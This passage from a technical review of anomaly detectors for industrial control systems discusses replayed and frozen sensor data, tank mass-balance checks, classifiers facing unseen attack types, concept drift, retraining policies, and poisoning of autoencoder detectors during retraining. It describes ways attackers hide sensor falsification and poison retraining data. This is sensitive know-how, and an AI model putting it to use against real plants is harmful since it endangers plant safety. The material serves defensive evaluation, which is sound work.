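| Autoencoder, one moment | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, recurrent | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Five of the six detectors missed frozen readings almost entirely. The sixth, PASAD, did better on them than on unaltered data. Its result differed from the first round because its formula gives the lowest score at the sensor's average, where the first round held the sensor. A reading frozen at the start of a disturbance can lie far from the average, and Erba notes that recall drops when it lies close.

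Erba counts a detector as passing a test even if it lost much of its recall. The mined invariants, for example, passed the shuffled replay test although their recall fell by two thirds. If a large loss of recall counted as failure, only the autoregressive model would have passed the shuffling test, and only PASAD would have passed the freezing test.

The combined detector in Erba's thesis had a recall of 1.00 on attacks disguised with either frozen or shuffled data, compared with 0.61 on undisguised attacks, so the crude disguises made the attacks easier to detect. Its linear model caught all of the shuffled data and 91% of the frozen data. Its check for unusually low variation caught 99% of the frozen data and none of the shuffled data. The detector became less effective once the attacker could replay 30 or more of the 43 signals.

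### The balance of a tank

A water tank shows why it helps to read several sensors over time. If $A$ is now the area of the tank's base and $L$ the water level, conservation of mass requires

$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. Suppose the tank has a base of 2 square metres, takes in 3 cubic metres an hour and releases 1. It gains 2 cubic metres an hour, so the level should rise by 1 metre an hour.

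Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading at 1.5 metres. PASAD or an autoregressive model that monitors only the level receives a steady value well within the usual range. The balance is wrong immediately, because the meters show the tank filling while the level reading stays constant. After six minutes, the reading is 10 centimetres too low.

How soon a detector can raise the alarm depends on the noise. The missing rise is only 0.28 millimetres a second, which a real level sensor might not resolve. If normal fluctuations reach 5 millimetres, the discrepancy exceeds them after 18 seconds. A check over a minute is therefore more reliable than one over one second, but it delays the alarm slightly.

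The balance also raises no alarm if every reading is held at its long-term average. Over several weeks a tank's average inflow and outflow are nearly equal, since otherwise it would overflow or run dry, so these averages satisfy the equation. A check for readings that vary too little catches this case, which is a good reason to combine the two, as Erba did.

### Detectors that learn physical relations

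Such a check doesn't require measuring every tank. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* estimates the balances from normal records by regressing each change in level on the plant's flow meter readings. It allows for noise by setting the tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals in normal operation. In one recorded SWaT attack, a tank's reported level fell while the meters showed water filling it, which violated the learned balance.

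The same work suggests how much a tank balance helps to catch false readings. The researchers scaled the flow readings but left the levels unchanged, then checked batches of this data against the learned rules. Every batch failed on SWaT and BATADAL. On WADI, where the learned rules covered pumps and valves but included no tank balances, 23.5% of the batches passed.

The rules caught a much smaller share of real attacks. A set of five rules flagged 12 of SWaT's 35 attack periods, and a set of nine flagged 20. Many attacks disturb parts of the plant that the rules don't describe, or stay within normal noise. When genuine recordings were cut up and joined in a different order, fewer than 0.4% of rows broke a rule, because the physics is correct everywhere except at the joins. On a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, the method found only three weak balances, and every batch passed. Physical rules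 of this kind work better for plants that store and move water than for plants in general.

Knowing the physics isn't enough to write good relations, because their exact form evidently has to come from the plant's own records. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues had a language model write checks for BATADAL. The checks written from both a plant description and normal data had an F1 of 0.88. With the description alone, F1 fell to about 0.60, because the relations were sensible but too loose for this network. With the data alone and every signal renamed, the model identified pumps and tanks from their behavior, and F1 was 0.86.

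Those checks were tested on the replayed and shifted readings in the BATADAL recordings, but not on constant signals or noise. They would probably detect a single frozen level, for the reason given in the tank example, but no experiment confirms this. Of these detectors, only Erba's combination both learns relations between tank levels and flows and has been tested on frozen and shuffled signals.

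An operator who sees a broken balance still has to work out the cause. Industrial devices commonly keep using the last value they received when updates stop arriving, so a failed link freezes a reading just as an attacker would. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can distinguish the possible causes. It simulated cyberattacks, physical faults, harmless changes and faulty sensors on the network used in BATADAL, and gave every method the results of ten checks, including one that compares each tank's change in level with its inflow meter. On familiar types of event, a hand-written set of rules had a macro F1 of 0.56 to 0.61, and a general-purpose model that answers in about a second had 0.62 to 0.64. At these scores, someone would often still have to inspect the tank in person.

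## Classifiers facing attacks they were not trained on

A supervised classifier can miss an undisguised attack if its training data contained nothing similar. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus et al., 2022) tested this by withholding whole types of attack from the training data. Papers on intrusion detectors for industrial networks often report detection rates above 99%, but for some of the withheld types the rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

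### What a random split measures

Kus and colleagues re-tested three classifiers from *Forget the Myth of the Air Gap*, by Lopez Perez, Adamsky and colleagues: a random forest, a support vector machine and a bidirectional LSTM. The LSTM reads a sequence of messages forwards and backwards, so on a live network it would have to wait for later messages before classifying an earlier one.

The data came from a laboratory gas pipeline at Mississippi State University and consist of 274,628 records of network messages, each with 17 features, including the device address, the message length, the pressure set point and the measured pressure. Lopez Perez and colleagues reported an F1 above 99% for the forest and above 96% for the LSTM. *IPAL* adapted the published code, reran it and reported an accuracy of 99.7% for the forest, 96.8% for the LSTM and 96.1% for the support vector machine.

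The scores are therefore reproducible, but they measure only how well a classifier detects the types of attack it was trained on. A random split puts every type of attack in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score 99% even if it would miss all types it had not seen.

Lopez Perez and colleagues used machine learning because signature-based tools, which compare traffic with a database of known attacks, can't detect attacks missing from the database. A classifier trained on labeled attacks may also miss attacks absent from its training data, and testing it on a random split of the same data would not reveal this.

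### Leaving one type out, then training on one alone

The attacks in the pipeline data fall into seven types. Two falsify the pressure reading, one crudely and one by imitating plausible behavior. Three send false commands, one to switch equipment, one to change control settings and one to misuse protocol functions. The other two are denial of service, which disrupts communication, and reconnaissance, which looks for devices on the network.

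In the first experiment, Kus and colleagues trained each classifier on normal data and every attack type except one, then measured how much of the missing type it detected. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attack types and $f_{\mathcal{A}\setminus\{a\}}$ is a classifier trained without type $a$, the result is

$$R_{-a} = P\big(f_{\mathcal{A}\setminus\{a\}}(x) = \text{attack} \;\big|\; x \text{ is of type } a\big)$$

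This setup is generous to the defender, who has examples of every attack but the new one. In the second experiment, they trained on normal data and a single attack type, then tested on the others. A plant with one recorded incident would be in roughly this position. The experiment also shows which attacks look similar to the classifier, because any detection of another type must come from the examples of that one attack.

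The classifiers classify individual messages, and an attack may consist of many, so a detection rate of 3.2% per message may correspond to a higher rate per attack. If each malicious message had an independent 3.2% chance of being flagged, an attack of 100 messages would raise at least one flag 96% of the time. But messages from the same attack tend to be alike, so the classifier may well miss them all. A few scattered flags would also be hard to tell from false alarms, since at a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 normal messages would raise at least one flag 63% of the time.

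Other withheld types remained easier to detect because they resembled attacks still in the training data. The similarity has to be in the features, whatever the attacker's purpose. For example, both kinds of false reading show up in the pressure field. If a forest learns from the crude kind that very high pressures are suspect, that cut-off may catch some of the subtler kind. It would not catch a false reading within the normal range of pressures, or a scan for devices, which shows up in the address field.

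### A boundary that leaves the third attack on the normal side

Suppose a classifier reads two features, the message rate $m$ and the reported pressure $p$, both scaled from 0 to 1. In normal operation, $m$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The training data contains two attacks, each of which changes only one feature. A flood of messages raises $m$ to 0.9, and a false high reading raises $p$ to 1.0.

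Adding the two features separates the classes perfectly:

| | $m$ | $p$ | $m + p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Flood (in training) | 0.9 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.3–1.5 |
| False high reading (in training) | 0.2–0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |
| False low reading (new) | 0.2–0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3–0.5 |

The classifier flags anything above 1.1 and makes no mistakes on the first three rows. A false low reading is just as abnormal as the high one, but it scores at most 0.5. This is further below the boundary than normal operation, so the classifier labels it normal with more confidence than it gives real normal data.

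Lowering the threshold can't fix this. The threshold would have to fall below 0.3 to catch the low readings, and the classifier would then flag all normal operation as well. A decision tree that flags $m > 0.65$ or $p > 0.8$ also misses the low readings, because nothing in training required a lower limit on pressure.

A detector trained only on normal data could learn the box in the first row and flag anything outside it, including the false low reading. It would also flag a harmless restart during which the pressure is 0.3. Neither approach would catch an attack whose features stay inside the box.

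### The same test on office traffic

In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* repeated the leave-one-out test with newer classifiers on a corrected dataset of office-network traffic. It set every detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%, so the detection rates are comparable. All four supervised classifiers detected at least 99.9% of the attacks when every type was in the training data. The table shows the detection rates for the four largest attack types when each was withheld from training, with two detectors trained only on normal traffic for comparison. One of those two is an isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data.

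| Withheld type | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest (normal only) | Autoencoder (normal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, one source | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Denial of service, many sources | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
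| Average over all six types | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

Every supervised classifier detected the many-source attack, probably because its traffic resembles that of the single-source attack, which was still in the training data. But the two neural networks missed about 96% of the single-source attack when trained on the many-source one. A defender therefore can't assume that training on either of two similar attacks will let a classifier detect the other, and has to test this by withholding each in turn.

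Chance also had a large effect. The random forest detected over 80% of the withheld port scans in two of five runs and about a quarter in the other three, although the runs differed only in random sampling and initialisation. A developer who ran the test once could have reported either figure.

On a second office dataset, the random forest detected an average of 83.3% of the attacks withheld from training, gradient boosting 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Both tree-based models did better there than on the first dataset, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which attacks the data contains.

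Flagging records that the classifier labeled with low confidence raised the average for gradient boosting from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered it for the random forest from 76.2% to 67.0%. The pressure example suggests one reason flagging does not always help, which is that a classifier may label an unfamiliar attack as normal with high confidence.

*Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes models that receive examples alongside the record they have to classify. A method failed the test if it was less than 80% accurate on any attack or misclassified any normal data. Each of the widely used classifiers failed at least once, while the new models passed when they received the maximum number of examples. The new models were trained on 700 classes of attack, which makes a new attack more likely to resemble a known one, but few plants could collect or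 simulate that variety.

### Training on normal data only

Some evidence favors normal-only detectors when the next attack is unknown. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) used the same office recordings and found that neural classifiers lost much of their recall on new attacks. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, held up better.

The last two columns of the table, however, show that the isolation forest and autoencoder detected far fewer attacks on average than even the weakest supervised classifier. The autoencoder gave a random attack record a higher score than a random normal one about 90% of the time, but a 1% false-positive rate requires an attack to score higher than 99% of normal records, and normal traffic contains many odd but harmless events.

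The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the second did not test a one-class support vector machine. But together they make it hard to claim that training only on normal data is better in general.

Tests on building-control traffic show a similar trade-off. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) compares five detectors trained only on normal traffic, using a simulated heating and ventilation system. Averaged over six attack types, the best detector had a recall of 0.958 and a precision of 0.798, so about one flag in five was false. Its average F1 was 0.864. Its F1 was about 0.99 on the three high-volume attacks, which implies an average of about 0.74 on the other three. The detectors had the most trouble with false data and tampering, the attacks most likely to affect the physical process.

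A detector trained only on normal data can also miss attacks, because it detects only those that change something it models. *IPAL* tested one detector that checks the average time between messages and another that checks their order. Both caught all of a flooding attack on a power-grid network. When an attacker altered values inside messages on another network, the timing detector caught 98% of the malicious messages. The order detector caught none, because the messages still arrived in the usual order. In a more advanced power-grid attack, the timing detector caught 0% and the order detector caught 95%.

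A supervised classifier can also catch new attacks by flagging too much. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest trained on very few labeled examples detected every new attack in one test, but its precision over the whole test set was 0.598, meaning about 40% of its flags were false.

### New campaigns and new plants

Withholding one attack campaign at a time is a less severe test than withholding a whole attack type, but it is often useful as well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this test so that related records never appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier may have trained on other campaigns of the same type, so the test shows whether it can recognise a repeat of a known attack. This requires at least two separate campaigns of each type, which many datasets lack.

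A classifier moved to another site faces different normal data too. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested supervised classifiers across two datasets, one covering connected devices, and found that classifiers that scored well on one did not reliably score well on the other. Industrial plants may differ from each other even more than these datasets do, since they can have different sensors, protocols and processes.

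In *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Wang (2026) tested classifiers on plants and attack types that were both new to them. Wang trained the classifiers on one attack type at a gas system and tested them on another type at a water-storage system, then repeated the test in the opposite direction. Five ordinary classifiers had average accuracies between 0.33 and 0.52 over four such tasks, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

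Wang's own method reached 0.84. It compresses each plant's records to the same number of features and groups them into clusters, each represented by one real record, the medoid. It then trains a classifier to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

The first term penalises errors on the labeled plant. The second pulls the new plant's medoids towards similar ones from the old plant, and the third rewards confident predictions on the new plant. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

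The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Compressing the two plants' data separately gives features that need not correspond, so the first feature might mostly reflect pressure at one plant and message timing at the other. An ordinary classifier can hardly succeed on such inputs. Wang's method also adapts to the new plant using the same unlabeled records it then classifies, which already include the unknown attacks. A plant that has not yet been attacked would have no attack records to adapt to. If a new attack's cluster lies closest to normal operation at the old plant, the second term will pull it towards "normal" and the third will increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

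The best-known public recordings of a gas pipeline and a water tank come with a warning from their makers that some settings give the attacks away. If Wang used these recordings, those settings could also account for part of the 0.84. A companion paper, *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026), reports accuracy gains of up to 49% from a related method on the same two kinds of system.

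Another option is to reuse only the detector's design and retrain it on the new plant's normal data. Few researchers have checked how well this works. *IPAL* surveyed 53 industrial detectors and found that three quarters had been tested in a single scenario. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) still lists the lack of such transfers among the field's main problems and notes that industrial control systems are rarely identical.

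*IPAL* retrained three detectors designed or tested on SWaT: a recurrent network, TABOR and PASAD. On the first stage of WADI, the recurrent network detected eight attacks, TABOR detected four and PASAD detected two. On a boiler process with noisier, less repetitive readings, the recurrent network detected two attacks and raised five false alarms, while PASAD detected two and raised 22 false alarms. TABOR, which had detected nine attacks on the first stage of SWaT, flagged most of the boiler data as abnormal.

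## Normal operation that changes after training

A detector can fail even at the plant that supplied its training data, because the plant changes. Filters clog, pumps wear, operators choose new set points and engineers replace valves. A detector trained only on normal data can raise the same alarm for a recalibrated sensor as for a falsified one.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) attributes drift to changes in the process, its surroundings or the sensors, and classifies it by timing. Drift is abrupt if a new pump changes a flow overnight, and incremental if a sensor's readings rise slowly for months. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour alternate for a while, for example when operators try out a new set point on some days. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, such as summer demand.

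### How a small shift multiplies alarms

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the alarm sits three standard deviations above the mean. The share of normal readings that raise it is

$$P(x > \mu + 3\sigma) = 1 - \Phi(3) = 0.00135$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At one reading a second, that is about 117 false flags a day. If the mean then rises by two standard deviations, the alarm sits only one standard deviation above it. The share becomes $1 - \Phi(1)$, or 15.9%, which is about 13,700 flags a day. The typical reading is still below the alarm, so an operator looking at a graph might see nothing wrong.

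A large shift in one sensor can outweigh all the others. Suppose a detector averages the squared gaps of 51 signals, each of which normally contributes 1, and one sensor's mean moves by 18 standard deviations. That sensor then contributes 325, which raises the average from 1 to 7.4 and could keep the alarm on permanently.

### Drift within the SWaT and WADI recordings

SWaT's training and test data come from the same 11 days, but some devices behave differently in the two parts. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) gives several examples. A water conductivity sensor read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training, and between 168 and 267 in the test period. A backup pump, which starts only when the main pump fails, never ran in the training data but did run during normal operation in the test data. The plant's correct response to a failed pump therefore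 looks like an anomaly to a detector trained on the first seven days. In WADI, one flow meter's maximum rose from 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training to 3.3 in the test data.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured this effect on five detectors. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of normal moments in the training data. On SWaT's test data, four then flagged 78% to 80% of normal moments. The fifth, GeCo, which builds its process models automatically from normal records, flagged 1.3%. The amount of drift that causes false alarms therefore depends on the detector as well as the plant.

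Detectors usually rescale each sensor's readings by their mean and standard deviation. Some researchers have calculated these from the test data itself, which removes much of the drift and so hides the problem in their published scores. A live detector can't do this, because it would need statistics from a period that hasn't finished. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) compared both methods on a published support vector machine that they rebuilt for *Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, an early version of their work on recurrent detectors. Its F1 on SWaT was 0.81 when they rescaled the test data by its own statistics and 0.28 with the training statistics.

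### The same plant in 2015 and 2019

Zizzo and colleagues then ran their own detector on a recording that SUTD made at SWaT in July 2019, more than three years after the original. Many sensors now covered different ranges, so the team first rescaled the data using means and standard deviations from two attack-free hours of the new recording, leaving everything else unchanged. The detector flagged virtually all the data, which made it useless.

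The team retrained the detector on the same two hours and tuned its thresholds on the attack data. F1 rose to 0.63, compared with 0.82 on the 2015 recording. They also tried setting the thresholds without any attack data, as most plants would have to. They inserted moments from other times into stretches of normal data to imitate unfamiliar but harmless behaviour, and used the largest accumulated residuals as the thresholds. With this method, F1 was 0.77 on the 2015 recording and 0.52 on the 2019 one.

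Drift explains only part of the difference between the recordings. One attack in the 2015 data lasts almost ten hours, contains over 63% of the attack points and is among the easiest to detect, which raises every detector's score. The 2019 recording has only six attacks, all much shorter. Retraining also used only two hours of data, which is very little. The comparison clearly shows that the old model had stopped working, but the gap that remained after retraining is a poor guide to the results a plant with more new data would get.

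The attacks in the 2019 recording began about a minute and a half to two minutes before the published times, so the team relabeled them by hand. A plant that tests its detector against a maintenance log could easily use wrong start times too.

### DAICS: updating after a false alarm

Abdelaty and colleagues designed DAICS to learn from its false alarms without full retraining. On SWaT, its main neural network uses 60 seconds of sensor and actuator data to predict sensor readings 50 seconds later. The network's final layers divide into sections, each of which predicts the readings of a group of sensors. For pumps and valves, DAICS lists every combination of states in the training data (146 for SWaT and 2,001 for WADI) and treats any other combination as an anomaly.

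The threshold for each group of sensors also moves. A second, smaller network forecasts the prediction error from its recent values, and DAICS sets

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \max(\hat{e})$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the list of forecast errors and $T_{\text{base}}$ is the mean plus one standard deviation of the error on normal data held back from training. A group of sensors raises an alarm only after its error has stayed above the threshold for 30 seconds.

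When DAICS raises an alarm, a technician decides whether it is false. If it is, DAICS adds the new combination of pump and valve states to its list, or adjusts the final layers for the affected group of sensors, using as few as 32 readings. The rest of the network stays the same, so an update takes less than a second.

| | SWaT, no updates | SWaT, with updates | WADI, no updates | WADI, with updates |
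|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,251 | 645 | 684 | 226 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

With updates, DAICS detected 33 of SWaT's 36 attacks, one of them only after it had ended, and 14 of WADI's 15. It also cut false alarms by half on one dataset and by two thirds on the other, which is good performance. But Abdelaty and colleagues chose its settings to maximise F1, which again requires recorded attacks.

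The updates also depend on the technician, who would have to judge 6.6 false alarms an hour on SWaT and 5.3 on WADI. Ignoring alarms that lasted less than five seconds reduced the SWaT figure to about two an hour without missing any more attacks. Raising the threshold to 20 seconds reduced it to about one, but DAICS then detected only 28 attacks. The results are for a technician who always recognises a false alarm. If a tired technician dismissed a real attack, DAICS would learn to accept it.

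### Raising the threshold

The easiest response to many false alarms is to raise the threshold. Suppose the detector in the earlier example measures distance from the old mean in both directions, and an engineer raises the threshold from three standard deviations to five. High readings now raise about as few alarms as they did before the drift. But a low reading raises an alarm only if it falls five standard deviations below the old mean, which is seven below the new one. An attacker can therefore hide a much larger fall in pressure. Updating the expected value to the new mean instead would have restored the margin of three standard deviations on both sides.

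Raising the threshold is enough only if attacks still score higher than normal operation. Shi and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On SWaT, two of the detectors that flagged most of the normal data still had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84, so a higher threshold could remove many false alarms and keep many detections. On WADI, one of these two had an AUC of 0.45, which means normal moments tended to score higher than attacks, and no threshold can correct that.

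In *iADCPS*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a moving threshold with an updated model. They simulated changes to a plant's equipment by deleting up to five devices from the test data and altering the values of up to five others by as much as 5%. Their method updates the model with 1,000 normal readings from the changed plant. To get more training data, it blends old readings with averages of the new ones in a ratio of 20 to 80. It sets the threshold by estimating the distribution of recent anomaly scores and picking the first point above the main peak where scores become very rare.

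| What the method updated | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Threshold only | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Model only | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Moving the threshold was enough on SWaT, but most of the improvement on WADI came from updating the model. However, random 5% changes are only a mild imitation of new equipment and don't resemble the shift in SWaT's chemical sensors.

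A threshold that follows recent scores could rise during an attack and miss it. Tian and colleagues assume that attacks are rare, so that normal scores form the main peak. During a long attack, high scores would stop being rare and the threshold could rise above them. The threshold in DAICS might also rise if an attacker increased the prediction error slowly.

### Leaving out the sensors that drift

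Zizzo and colleagues kept SWaT's chemical sensors out of their detector altogether. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, based the choice on a modified version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sensor's readings in two periods. The standard test computes

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

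where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of readings at or below $x$ in each period. If 90% of the new readings are below 250 and none of the old ones are, $D$ is at least 0.9. Kravchik and Shabtai found a small difference for the level of one SWaT tank and a very large one for the conductivity sensor.

They compared the training data with the test data, which a plant can't do before it installs a detector. The plant could instead compare data from two past periods. This would probably find the sensors that drift most, but not a sensor that starts drifting later, for example because the plant changes its chemical supplier.

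An attacker can falsify an excluded sensor without directly changing any reading the detector checks. Four of SWaT's attacks falsified only a chemical analyser. One version of Zizzo and colleagues' detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors and caught one of the four, through the attack's effects on the rest of the plant. The version that also monitored pumps and valves caught three. Excluding a drifting sensor is therefore safest when other equipment reacts to it. A simple alarm could flag dangerous readings from the excluded sensor, since safe limits for water chemistry don't change when the baseline does.

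### When to retrain

Moriano and colleagues distinguish retraining, in which a new model learns from the old and new data together, from incremental learning, which adjusts the existing model to the latest data. They also distinguish blind updates, which happen regularly whether or not anything has changed, from informed updates, which follow a signal such as rising error. Some methods use both blind and informed updates. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026), for example, updates its model regularly and also uses the detector's performance to adapt to drift.

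Blind updates can do harm when nothing has drifted. A model that learns only from a recent window forgets older behaviour, including rare but normal events such as the start of a backup pump. Shi and colleagues found the same risk in a simpler update. Every hour, they updated the average and spread of each detector's normal residuals from a 12-hour window, without changing its neural network or process model. They paused the updates while alarms were unusually frequent, to keep attacks out of the window.

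They tested this on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, which they first sorted by how much the scores had risen. They measured the rise by taking the median score in each hour of the test recording, then the median of those, and comparing it with the level expected in normal operation. Eight combinations had stayed close to that level, and updating made all of them worse. GeCo's AUC on SWaT, for example, fell from 0.89 to 0.52. Of the seven with much higher scores, four improved, including the detector whose AUC on WADI rose from 0.45 to 0.79. The other three, all on SWaT, got slightly worse.

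| Policy | Mean AUC over 15 combinations |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Always update | 0.759 |
| Update only where scores had risen | 0.809 |

Updating everything was hardly better than not updating at all. The selective policy did better, but it needed the whole test recording, which a live plant wouldn't have yet. It also didn't work reliably on a set of short batch processes, where updating improved results on only five of the 17 recordings it selected.

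Pausing retraining during alarms didn't always keep attacks out of the training data. SWaT's longest attack could fill most of a 12-hour training window, and a detector retrained on those readings as normal is unlikely to flag them. An attacker could also deliberately supply retraining data that makes the detector less likely to flag a later attack.

A plant can at least check a new model before using it. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies this step for network detectors, cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. A sensible precaution is to keep a fixed set of recorded or simulated attacks and reject any retrained model that misses more of them than the old one did. This would catch a general loss of sensitivity, but it won't reveal a weakness to an attack outside the set.

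### Detecting the drift itself

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference period and signals when the two differ. Engineers can use it to decide when to consider retraining, but it also produces false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with data that hadn't drifted. The population stability index, a measure widely used in industry, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, on about 12 days when it held 150, and on fewer than two days when it held 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. Another common method raised few false alarms but detected almost no drift.

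Singh used census records, which are independent of one another. Readings taken a second apart at a plant are nearly identical, and 200 of them cover just over three minutes. A tank might only fill during that time, so the batch would differ from a week of history even without drift. A plant would need windows long enough to cover several full process cycles, which delays the warning.

Rare drift is hard to isolate for the same reason that rare attacks are. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a drift detector for network traffic that averaged 84% recall and 50% precision when only a small part of the traffic had drifted. If those averages cover two classes, drifted and unchanged, precision must have been close to 100% on unchanged traffic and close to zero on drifted traffic, which would mean that almost everything the detector flagged as drift was unchanged.

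The attack detector's own error is not a reliable sign of drift. Hinder and colleagues argue that a model's error is only loosely tied to drift and that the connection depends heavily on the model. The SWaT results support this, since the same normal data triggered almost constant alarms from four detectors but barely affected GeCo.

Newer detectors are meant to keep working while normal operation changes. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) reports false-positive rates 76% lower on average for a method that recognises transitions from one normal pattern to another. The method was designed for one signal at a time, because signals can drift at different times. Most plants have dozens of signals, and an attack may show up only in the relation between them.

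None of these methods can distinguish wear from an attack by the size of the change. If a sensor's mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation a day and the detector adjusts every night, false flags rise only from 117 to about 161 a day, and after three weeks the detector accepts a level that would originally have raised thousands of flags. It could come to accept slow manipulation in the same way. In *Learn to Adapt*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) describe this risk for an industrial plant, where an attacker who controls some sensors changes their readings so slowly that neither the attack detector nor the drift detector reacts, and the plant stores the altered readings as normal data. They built a drift detector to resist such changes by comparing new samples with known classes, both individually and in groups. It performed well on network data, but they did not test it on process readings.

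Tank balances offer some independent evidence, because they still hold when summer demand changes the levels and flows. All 25 blocks of normal data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL passed the physical rules in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, although the SWaT and WADI blocks span two weeks at most. A slowly falsified level reading would eventually break the balance if the flow meters were still accurate. A worn flow meter would break it too, so someone has to check the meter against a separate instrument before accepting its readings as the new normal.

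## Detectors poisoned while they retrain

A plant that retrains its detector to keep up with drift uses its own recent readings as training data, so an attacker who controls a sensor supplies part of that data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020) tested whether such an attacker could teach an autoencoder to accept an attack, and concluded that autoencoders were robust. But by December, Kravchik and colleagues, working with Battista Biggio, had poisoned the same kind of detector so that it accepted most of the attacks they tried.

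In both papers, the attacker falsifies a sensor's readings before they reach the PLC, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. For example, the attacker might report a low level in a full tank so that the PLC keeps filling it. A detector trained on clean data would flag the false level. In most of the concealment experiments, the attacker had more access and could send the detector different readings from the ones the PLC received.

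### Choosing data that someone else will learn from

The attacker can't edit the detector's model and can only influence it through the data it learns from. Kravchik and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L(Y^a, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad g(D_p, w^*) \leq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad g(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \leq \tau$$

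The inner level, on the right of the first line, is the detector's ordinary training. It finds the model parameters $w^*$ that best reconstruct the genuine training data $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with the poison $D_p$. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison to minimize the error $L$ on the planned attack $Y^a$. The problem is hard to solve because the poison affects this error only through what the detector learns.

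In the second line, $g$ is the detector's anomaly score and $\tau$ is its threshold. The poison must raise no alarm because the researchers assume the plant retrains only on data that raised none. Normal data kept out of training, $D_{\text{val}}$, must also raise no alarm, or the operators would notice a problem with the new model.

Defenders who check each retrained model only on clean recordings of normal operation won't discover successful poisoning, because the attacker has chosen the poison to pass that check. Testing the model on a fixed set of attacks could reveal the poisoning, but only if one of those attacks resembles the one the attacker is preparing.

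Both papers use the same two methods to find the poison, interpolation and back-gradient optimisation.

### From February to December

The February experiment used ten attacks from the SWaT recordings, each of which falsified a sensor's readings. Many of the false readings were far outside the sensor's normal range. One tank level reached 1.8 on a scale where the training readings ran from 0 to 1. Kravchik and Shabtai found such large attacks impossible to hide by poisoning, so they used milder versions.

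Even then, only four of the ten got past the detector, and one had been below the threshold before any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the detector's input stopped the other three, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the fourth. The researchers suggested that physical processes link the signals too closely for an attacker to change just one, and that a small network has few spare parameters for learning an exception.

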